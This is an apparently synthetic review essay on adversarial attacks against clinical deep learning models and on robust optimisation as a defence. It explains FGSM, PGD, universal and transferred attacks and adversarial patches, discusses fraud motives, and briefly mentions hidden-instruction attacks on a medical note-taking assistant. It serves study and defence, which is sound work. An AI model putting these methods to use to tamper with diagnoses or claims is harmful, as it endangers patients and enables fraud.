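# Adversarial robustness of clinical deep learning models and robust optimisation as a reliability safeguard

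## Clinical models and adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the correct answer after someone has made a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Clinical deep learning models are neural networks with many layers that take a scan, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a patient's record and return a diagnosis or a risk estimate. Researchers have found that a change too faint for a clinician to notice can reverse such a model's output. The main remedy they have proposed is robust optimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest loss under the worst case in a stated set of possibilities. This is called adversarial training when the model is a neural network and an attack run during training approximates the worst alteration of each input. Its advocates say it protects against tampering, and some say it also makes clinical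 models more dependable under the ordinary variation of hospital data.

### Two clinical models

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a much-copied image classifier, a 121-layer network that takes a frontal chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and outputs the probability that it shows pneumonia. The team trained and tested the network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, while four radiologists averaged 0.387.

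Models that use patient records take tables of measurements as input instead of images. In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) used a public database of intensive care stays to set up a standard task, which is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital from the first 48 hours of 17 variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. Of the 21,139 stays in their data, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. For each hour, they record the last measured value of each variable. They fill gaps with the previous value, or with a preset normal value if there is no previous one, and add a flag for whether the value was measured. This gives 76 numbers an hour, or 3,648 per patient, which go into a long short-term memory network that processes the hours in order and carries a running summary forward.

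Developers train both kinds of model by minimising an average loss. The loss for one patient is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If a patient has pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Rajpurkar and colleagues also weighted the cases, because pneumonia is rare in their data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 1,353 of the 112,120 images carry that label, so an error on a positive image weighs roughly 80 times as much as an equally bad error on a negative one. The average does not cover images that are very close to the training images but not among them.

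During training, the gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each of the network's weights changes, and the training program moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also gives a gradient with respect to the input. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, this gradient has one number per pixel, showing how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises, leaving the weights unchanged.

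Clinical papers mostly report performance as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A version of CheXNet extended to 14 diseases reached 0.768 for pneumonia, which means that when a patient with pneumonia was paired with one without it, the patient with pneumonia received the higher score about 77% of the time. Because the AUC averages over pairs, a model with a high AUC can still make gross errors on individual patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues' model predicted death within the next 24 hours with an AUC of 0.91, but for a few patients it gave no high probability of death even in the last hour of life. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test data from the same source as the training data.

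### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named "adversarial examples" in networks that classify photographs and handwritten digits. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class, and for every image they tried they found a change that was hard to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that no long search was necessary. They computed the input gradient once and moved every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. On one photograph, an amount equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

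For medical images, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the definition in its usual form. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the alteration. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y while the size of δ is at most ε. The alterations that satisfy the limit make up the perturbation set, and ε (epsilon) is its size. There are three common ways to measure δ:

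- The l∞ limit, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, caps the change to any one pixel. Every pixel may change, but none by much.
- The l2 limit, √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε, caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the alteration.
- The l1 limit, Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε, caps the total change, which an attacker may spend on a few pixels or spread over all of them.

Dong and colleagues mainly use the l∞ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 2/255 allows each pixel of an 8-bit image to change by up to two grey levels. Models that use patient records have no comparable natural unit. Harutyunyan and colleagues divide each numeric variable by its standard deviation, so the same ε would correspond to different absolute changes in heart rate and glucose.

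The definition requires the label y to stay the same, which no limit on pixel values can guarantee. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, dropped the pixel limit. They had an image generator redraw each X-ray under a text prompt tuned to make a classifier fail, then asked clinicians to read the results. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the classifiers' AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, while the clinicians' reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images. In a task with many diseases, it stayed the same for only 73.8%. For the rest, the redrawing had changed what a clinician would report, so a changed classifier output is not clearly an error, and those images do not qualify as adversarial examples.

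Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy when every test input is altered in the worst way an attack can find within the perturbation set. Because the set always includes leaving the input unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Researchers most often search for the worst alteration with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the perturbation set after each step.

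PGD needs the input gradient, which requires access to the model's internals. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few outsiders have this knowledge, but NIST says white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was built and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the outputs if they include probabilities, or search along the boundary between two answers if they are only labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also avoid querying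 the target beforehand by training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and submitting the result to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between models, though unevenly. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, between 2% and 87% of the images made to fool one classifier also fooled another.

### Why tiny changes suffice

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, and the arithmetic is short enough to do for an X-ray. Take a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes n = 50,176, and a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

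s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε = 2/255, or about 0.0078. The alteration that raises the score most brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. (Pixels already fully black or white leave slightly less room, which the calculation ignores.) Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but all the contributions have the same sign:

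50,176 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.39

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of pneumonia, as in logistic regression, a shift of 0.39 raises a patient's predicted probability from 45% to 55%. This crosses the 50% threshold at which many systems change their answer.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by the same ε. Most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n terms with random signs has a typical size, measured as its standard deviation, of √n times one term, and √50,176 is 224:

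224 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0018

The patient's probability rises from 45% to about 45.04%. Both alterations change every pixel by the same amount and would look equally faint to a viewer, but the chosen alteration is 224 times as effective. This ratio grows with resolution and would be 1,024 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The largest possible shift in the score also depends on how the size of the perturbation is measured. Under an l2 limit, it is ε times the length of the weight vector, here 0.224. Under an l1 limit, it is ε times the largest single weight, so turning one pixel from black to white moves this score by only 0.001. This kind of model is vulnerable because it adds up very many small contributions, and an l∞ limit lets an attacker use all of them.

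Real networks show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and made adversarial versions with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. The network misclassified all of them, but random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The linear account does not carry over exactly to deep networks, because many of them are linear only in pieces, with a different slope in each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its gradient-sign alteration crosses many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image, so the formula cannot predict how far a deep network's score will move. Thousands of coordinated small changes can still add up where random ones cancel.

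Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, trained a network with the CheXNet design to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs on chest X-rays. A one-step gradient attack with ε = 0.021, about five grey levels, reduced its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. The study is small, with 600 training and 150 test images, and the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 54% to 70%. The 27-point fall is well beyond that uncertainty, but a network trained on 600 images may be more fragile than a commercial product.

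### Three meanings of robustness

The linear calculation shows that the harm from an alteration depends on its direction, and scanner artefacts are not chosen to raise the loss. Gabriel and Yusuf's conclusion that clinical models may already be failing in routine use as they do on adversarial examples therefore does not follow from their evidence, which is that differences in scanner calibration and JPEG compression change pixels by similar amounts. Real artefacts are not independent random changes to each pixel either, since blur, for instance, changes neighbouring pixels together. Their harm to a model has to be measured separately.

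The word "robustness" obscures such distinctions because it has several meanings. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found eight in 274 publications, including tolerance of missing data and of wrong training labels. Three are relevant to the claim that robust optimisation makes clinical models reliable: resistance to deliberately chosen alterations, to corruptions and to distribution shift. The first is adversarial robustness, as defined above.

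A corruption is a degradation not designed to mislead the model, such as noise, blur, compression or altered contrast. Robustness to corruption is naturally measured as an average. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it as the probability that the model still gives the correct label when the alteration is drawn at random from a stated distribution. They tested two standard networks on images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The smaller one, ResNet-18, had a clean accuracy of 90.68%. It was right 77.03% of the time under random changes of colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 had a higher clean accuracy but was only slightly better under motion blur, at 40.74%. Ordinary degradation can therefore do as much harm as an attack, and clean accuracy is a poor guide to that harm.

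Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, caused by changes in patients, scanners or hospital practices rather than by deliberate alterations to images. Zech and colleagues trained the CheXNet design on pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. Much of the higher figure came from differences between the two hospitals rather than signs of disease. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the others, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the source hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases. When they rebalanced the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate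 of pneumonia, the drop in Indiana disappeared. Shift can also occur within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution, the second collected over a longer period, and found an AUC of 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses this problem by taking the worst case over patient populations instead of over alterations to single inputs.

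The central question about robust optimisation in medicine is whether resistance to chosen alterations also brings resistance to corruptions and distribution shift. Little of the answer follows from logic alone. A model that withstands every alteration within ε also withstands every random one within ε. But this guarantee rarely covers motion blur, which usually changes the pixels along an edge by far more than 2/255, and it does not cover distribution shift, because an X-ray of a patient in Indiana is not an alteration of any X-ray from New York.

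Any wider benefit would have to come indirectly, through the patterns on which the model relies. Dong and colleagues describe an influential explanation that attributes adversarial examples to nonrobust features, patterns that help prediction on ordinary data but that a tiny alteration can reverse. If a network recognises a hospital by features of this kind, such as faint textures left by a particular scanner, then training against small alterations could weaken its reliance on them and improve its results at other hospitals. But the influential features that Zech and colleagues found included the markers that radiographers place in the image to show left and right. These are large and bright, and a change of two grey levels cannot hide them, so a network could pass every test at ε = 2/255 and still base its predictions on which hospital took the image.

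## Deciding which input changes a clinical model must withstand

A claim that a clinical model is robust has a definite meaning only once the developer states the perturbation set, which is the set of input changes the model must withstand. A chest X-ray classifier might give the same prediction after any change of up to two grey levels per pixel but a different one after the image is rotated by five degrees. To choose the set, a developer must decide who or what alters the input, where this happens between patient and model, what an attacker would know, and how large the alteration may be.

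### Who could make the change, and where

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, describes five kinds of attacker, including patients, clinicians, insurers and cybercriminals. Patients rarely have access to a model, but they supply some of its data, particularly in telemedicine. A patient might want to hide a stigmatised condition, or look sicker to move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians usually have only black-box access, and a dishonest one could profit from unnecessary treatment. Insurers and similar organisations may have the strongest financial motive but have little access, so they would probably need a partner. Cybercriminals can enter through outdated operating systems and known flaws in the archives that store a hospital's scans.

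The fifth attacker is the company that hosts the model, which may know everything about it. The survey includes a white-box attack on a biomedical image model that assumes a malicious host working with clinicians. Such a host could change the model's answers directly, so the experiment is better read as a worst-case test than as a likely attack.

*Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, 2026) lists points of risk in imaging, from the electronic order through the scanner and archive to the workstation and report. The point of entry limits what an attacker can do. Someone who controls the link between archive and model can compute a separate alteration for every image and change each pixel independently. Someone holding the camera can change only the angle, the lighting or what is in front of the lens. A billing clerk can change codes but not pixels.

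### The incentive argument

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019), a preprint first posted in 2018 by a group at Harvard and MIT, makes the best-known argument that someone would want to attack a clinical model. With white-box access, the group fooled classifiers of eye, chest and skin images on every test image. Much of the preprint is about the financial motive for such attacks. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often require a particular test as proof of a diagnosis before they pay. The group expected insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation next, which would let anyone able to manipulate the algorithm influence the payment.

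Their hypothetical cases cover three specialties. A dermatologist paid per procedure adds noise to photographs of moles so that the insurer's classifier approves surgery. A drug company alters chest scans so that a model's tumour measurements make a trial look successful. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy alters mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

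A fraudster could more simply submit another patient's image, but the preprint argues that an insurer could check whether the image belongs to the patient, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An adversarially altered image would pass this check because the alteration leaves those personal features in place. The group also thought medicine was unusually exposed for technical reasons. Experts disagree about borderline images, which makes tampering with them hard to prove. Hospitals capture images in standard positions, so an alteration need not survive changes of viewpoint. Most medical classifiers are adapted from a few public network designs, which helps an attacker who has to work with a substitute model.

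Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, shifted the emphasis to billing, where they could cite existing practices such as upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. Other manipulation involves no false statement. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as hypertension, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse claims that combined it with obesity. In the article's illustration, replacing one true code with three others turns a refusal into an approval. Adversarial methods could automate the search for such combinations.

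Some of the motives the article describes for altering a model's inputs are sympathetic. A doctor certain that a patient needs an opioid might add phrases to the record to lower the risk score from an insurer's model. A company might add noise to post-treatment images to improve a borderline trial result for a product that could save lives.

The article also discusses whether to build defences early. Early action could make systems more resilient before attacks begin, and hospital software is hard to change later. For example, according to the preprint, most hospitals in 2013 still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978. The case for waiting draws on the early internet, whose designers deliberately left many problems to be solved when they arose. Rules written too soon could rest on wrong assumptions about attackers. The defences then available reduced accuracy and no adequate one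 was in sight, so a ban on vulnerable models could deny millions of patients the benefits of those models.

Finlayson and colleagues recommended modest steps, chiefly storing a hash of the data at the moment of capture. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change, so investigators could compare it with the hash of the data that reached the model. This method would miss an image altered before the camera recorded it, a gap already identified in the preprint. An ophthalmologist could alter the image this way by fixing a small patterned patch to the camera lens.

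### What survives of it

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Samuel Finlayson, the policy paper's lead author, wrote that adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He thought first of problems such as dataset shift, models that learn confounders, and discriminatory bias. He called the attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. If they began to, he expected doctors to hesitate over plainly fraudulent images but to feel comfortable rotating or rescaling a photograph, or choosing the most favourable of several. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use adversarial attacks to hurt patients, noting that pacemaker hacks had been possible for over a decade but few people seemed motivated to try them.

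He did defend the billing case, noting that insurers already used machine learning for first decisions on claims, hospitals spent up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and some providers were investing in software to optimise it. Later research supports the premise that claims are contested. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* (2023) cites estimates that fraud accounts for 3% to 10% of US health spending, and a survey of 26 papers that use machine learning to detect upcoding.

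Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that much of what the *Science* article calls an attack may be a correction. He defined a workaround as an input crafted to make a model correct a mistake, whereas an adversarial example makes it commit one. The two are opposites in a laboratory, where researchers know the right answer, but can look identical in a clinic, where often nobody does. Slee concluded that hashing would block both and reduce doctors to supervised data entry, which would benefit the insurer. He also criticised the case for delay, because a hospital that compares a doctor's diagnosis with a machine's but leaves out the later cost of governing the machine will underestimate what the machine costs.

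Slee's point about definitions holds. A borderline mole or a disputed prescription may have no agreed label, and a developer cannot calculate robust accuracy on such cases without deciding whose judgement counts as correct. His point about cost also holds, although the article recommends some early safeguards as well as delay. His objection to hashing is weaker. A hash made at capture exposes only later changes to the stored data, which few honest workarounds would need. The doctor can still choose the angle, the photograph and the billing codes, and the workarounds Slee describes are choices about what to enter.

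The incentive argument is therefore strong for billing, where the conflict of interest, the models and the manipulation already exist. For images, it depends on whether a payer or regulator ties a decision to a classifier's output. Even then, people would tend to choose the manipulation that is easiest and carries the least legal risk. The developer of an insurer's mole classifier should test rotations and hand-picked photographs before pixel noise.

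Billing also suggests how much a realistic attacker would know about the model. Clinicians told Finlayson that they get no formal explanation of why insurers refuse claims, so they work by trial and error, as black-box attackers do. One doctor cannot learn much this way, but a billing company that submits thousands of claims a month could.

### Whether anyone has done it

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. In late 2026, a short search of the web, research literature and news found no corroborated attack of this kind on a deployed clinical model, though it did not cover incident databases. Few records exist anyway. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Keen that no published data exist on successful cyberattacks against radiology departments specifically.

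AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), published on an anonymous website, alleges that such an attack took place over six weeks on the chest X-ray model of an NHS trust in the east of England. An intruder supposedly added one fixed pattern, of at most four grey levels, to between 340 and 400 images. The report names neither the trust nor the vendor, and a news search found no confirmation from a trust, a regulator or the press. The pattern's supposed purpose, to produce confident negative answers, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the vendor noticed it because scores moved towards the middle of the range. Without corroboration, the report is not evidence that the attack happened.

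The better-documented incidents involve ordinary software flaws or other kinds of AI. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images, and took full control of a university server. They did not need to mislead a diagnostic model. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer (2026) demonstrated an attack on an AI note-taking assistant, which is used with more than two million patients a week and is not a diagnostic model. The attack worked partly through instructions hidden in the material the assistant processes.

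These cases show that outsiders can reach medical software, but an intruder with such access can often make money more simply through ransomware. US healthcare organisations suffered 460 ransomware attacks in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by Keen. The lack of confirmed adversarial attacks on clinical models suggests that such attacks are not common. It is weaker evidence against rare ones, because a hospital that keeps no digital fingerprint of the original image has little chance of noticing a change that its radiologists cannot see.

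### What researchers have studied

Security researchers have not divided their effort according to these incentives. Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles from security and AI venues over ten years and compared them with medical uses of AI. Of these studies, 43.8% concerned evasion, meaning adversarial examples submitted to a finished model, and 8.2% concerned attacks that make a model unavailable or useless. Image diagnosis accounted for 41.1% of the research and disease risk prediction for 2%.

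For risk prediction, the survey describes only two evasion attacks. One replaces codes in a patient's electronic record, and the other targets a model that predicts cancer susceptibility from genetic and other molecular data. The survey found no attacks on AI for surgical guidance. Its list of applications includes automatic coding of clinical notes but has no category for insurers' claims models, where Finlayson found the strongest incentives. Developers of image classifiers can therefore borrow a perturbation set from a large literature, but developers of risk or claims models will often have to define their own. The shortage of published attacks on risk and claims models is not evidence that they are safe.

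### Forged findings

A different kind of tampering changes what the image shows. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used a generative network to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them, and the altered scans deceived three radiologists and a screening model. Chang and colleagues describe a similar system, Jekyll, which redraws a chest X-ray or retinal image so that it appears to show a disease the attacker chooses.

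A convincing fake tumour added to a scan changes the correct reading of the image, so the forged scan is not an adversarial example. Adversarial training cannot help, because a model that ignored the fake tumour would also have to ignore real ones that look the same. A radiologist offers no protection either, since reporting a tumour would be the correct reading of the forged image. The remedy is to verify that the scan has not been altered since the scanner produced it, and a hash computed at capture is well suited to this.

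A forger must get the file into the hospital's system as well as deceive the reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports that, at a European radiology congress in 2026, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described a possible future form of extortion in which criminals insert some false scans and charge the hospital for a list of them.

### Changes without an attacker

Most changes to clinical data are not deliberate attacks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends testing models against variation in how images are acquired, missing inputs, corrupted inputs and distribution shift, as well as malicious use. Two texts with the same lead author differ on whether adversarial tests reveal anything about the non-malicious changes. The *Science* article says that adversarial noise has a near-zero chance of arising by accident, and so does not show that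 a model is unreliable in itself. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson adds that adversarial techniques help to assess worst-case performance on new kinds of data, and that the failures matter for trust in any safety-critical use. The FAQ's argument holds only if the perturbation set resembles the changes that occur in a hospital, and a set defined by an ε limit often does not.

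Suppose, for example, that electronic noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and is independent in each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray. About 2,300 pixels (4.6%) then change by more than two grey levels, so the image falls outside the set ε = 2/255, although a viewer would barely notice the noise. The largest change to any pixel is usually between four and five levels, so ε = 5/255 would cover most such images. But that limit would also require the model to withstand coordinated changes of five levels in all 50,176 pixels, which noise will practically never produce.

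An l2 limit has the same defect. The typical length of this noise is

√50,176 × 1 = 224 grey levels

A limit large enough to cover the noise would again allow coordinated changes that do far more harm than the noise does. The average measure that Zhang and colleagues used suits this source of error better than any worst-case measure.

Compression and positioning need other perturbation sets because neither fits a small ε. JPEG compression discards fine detail within blocks of eight by eight pixels, so its errors gather around edges and depend on the quality setting. Turning an image slightly can change the pixels along a bone's edge by far more than two grey levels. Both changes have few degrees of freedom, so a developer can test the model at every compression setting the hospital uses and at every angle from −5° to 5° in half-degree steps. The angles require only 21 versions of each image.

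Laboratory data can contain both measurement errors and unit mistakes. If a glucose test is accurate to within 5%, a reading of 100 mg/dL stands for a true value between roughly 95 and 105. An ε limit describes this error well if each test has its own limit. The same glucose level is about 5.6 mmol/L, so mistakenly entering 5.6 in a field meant for mg/dL lowers the value by 94.4. If the data are divided by the standard deviation, a limit of ε = 0.1 would cover that mistake only if glucose had a standard deviation of at least 944 mg/dL. For unit mistakes, a more suitable set of allowed changes lets one or two values change by a lot and the rest not at all. In the intensive care data of Harutyunyan and colleagues, a wrong value would also be carried forward until the next measurement, so one mistake could alter several hours of input.

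A diagnosis code is either right or wrong, so it is sensible to limit the number of codes added, removed or replaced. Free text is similar. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on automatic coding that used small typing errors, reasoning that hurried clinical notes already contain many. An attacker can make the same edits as a tired clinician, but chooses the most damaging ones.

An ε limit therefore describes bounded measurement error and slight changes in overall brightness better than most other accidental changes. Worst-case testing can still be useful without an attacker, when nobody knows how often a change occurs or when a single failure would be serious. The limits in the table are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with values measured at the hospitals concerned.

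| Source of change | Plausible perturbation set | Intelligent adversary assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with stored or transmitted images | Any change of up to 2/255 per pixel | Yes |
| Patch on a lens or in the scene | Any pattern within a small area, at any position | Yes |
| Favourable choice of photograph | Small rotations and rescalings, and every image taken at the visit | Yes, with little technical skill |
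| Manipulated billing codes | A few codes added, removed or replaced, each defensible from the record | Yes |
| Data supplied by patients | Any answers or photographs the patient could credibly submit | Yes |
| Forged finding | None, because the correct reading of the image changes; check the file's origin | Yes |
| Electronic noise | Random noise of measured strength, judged by the average result | No |
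| Compression | Every quality setting in use | No |
| Patient positioning | Rotations of up to 5° and small shifts | No |
| Laboratory imprecision | A percentage range for each test | No |
| Unit or typing error | One or two values replaced by any value the system accepts | No |
| Accidental miscoding or missing data | A few codes or measurements wrong or absent | No |
| New hospital, scanner or patient group | None around a single input; consider a set of patient populations | No |

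## Attacking medical image models

Two attacks dominate the medical literature on pixel perturbations bounded in the l∞ norm. Both use the input gradient, but they differ in how often they calculate it.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. If L is the loss, x the image and y its correct label, the altered image is

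x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's entry in the gradient ∇ₓL, not its size. FGSM finds the worst alteration for a linear model, but in a deep network the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the original image, and a full step of ε may go beyond that region.

PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

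xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)))

Here α is the step size, t counts the steps, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the perturbation set. Under an l∞ limit, if a pixel has moved by more than ε, the projection resets it to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, ε is two grey levels and α is half a level. Four upward steps take the pixel to 122. A fifth would take it to 122.5, but the projection returns it to 122. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves back down.

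The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10, so a pixel could move 2ε in total, enough to cross its whole allowed range. With 20 steps of ε/40, it could move only ε/2 from its starting point, and much of the set would go unexplored. Steps close to ε have the same weakness as FGSM. PGD usually starts at a random point inside the set, so a tester can repeat the search from several starting points and keep the worst result.

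PGD's extra gradient calculations can reveal weaknesses that FGSM misses. At ε = 1/255, FGSM reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' skin lesion classifier from 87.62% to 29.98%, while PGD reduced it to 0.43%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overestimated the classifier's robust accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. PGD can also miss adversarial examples that a better search would find, so testers also use AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks.

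### Targeted, universal and transferred attacks

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any. To make PGD targeted, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the desired one and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. With many classes, a targeted attack is harder but more useful to a fraudster, who needs the diagnosis that triggers a payment.

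A universal attack uses one fixed pattern for every image, so the attacker can compute it in advance. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns by going through the training images in random order, adding an FGSM alteration for each and keeping the total within a size limit. On chest X-rays, a pattern of at most about ten grey levels changed how an Inception-v3 network classified 79.8% of test images, against 3.0% for a random pattern of the same size. This limit is much larger than the one needed for the image-by-image attacks of Ma and colleagues. Targeted patterns also worked, and one made the skin model classify 94.4% of images as melanoma. The attacker may not need medical images, since *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports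 that ordinary photographs can replace the training images when computing the pattern.

A transferred attack is computed on a substitute model. Its transferability, or how often it also fools the target, depends on how similarly the two models divide the space of images. Untargeted patterns that Hirano and colleagues computed on Inception-v3 changed the predictions of networks with other architectures for about 45% of skin images, 10% of chest X-rays and 2% of retinal scans. Their targeted patterns barely transferred.

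### The first medical demonstrations

In a preprint, Finlayson and colleagues described some of the first adversarial attack experiments on medical classifiers. They trained three ResNet-50 networks to detect, respectively, diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, pneumothorax (air around the lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma. Each network was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Pre-training is common in medical imaging because labelled medical images are scarce. They attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and half that if they run from −1 to 1.

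They also tested adversarial patches, which are small images that an attacker pastes over part of the picture. To make a patch, they maximised the average probability of the wrong answer over many training images, positions, rotations and sizes, so that one patch would work almost anywhere. A patch is visible and changes pixels by more than any small ε limit allows. As a control, they pasted in pieces of ordinary medical images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class.

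| Accuracy (AUC) | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
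| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |

An AUC near zero means the model gave nearly every healthy patient a higher disease score than nearly every sick one. Under the white-box PGD attack, the networks gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so a rule that referred only uncertain cases to a doctor would have caught none of them.

Finlayson and colleagues call the transferred attacks black-box, but they created them on a second network with the same design as the target, which is closer to what NIST calls a gray-box attack. An outsider who had to guess the design, pre-training and training data would probably do worse, but the experiment could not show how much worse.

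### Are medical models easier to attack?

Besides its argument about incentives, the preprint argued that standard images and standard networks leave medicine unusually exposed. Ma and colleagues went further and concluded that medical models are easier to fool than models trained on everyday photographs. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the same three kinds of image. At ε = 1/255, a change of at most one grey level, PGD reduced accuracy from 91.03% to zero on retinal photographs and from 93.99% to zero on chest X-rays. They wrote that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255.

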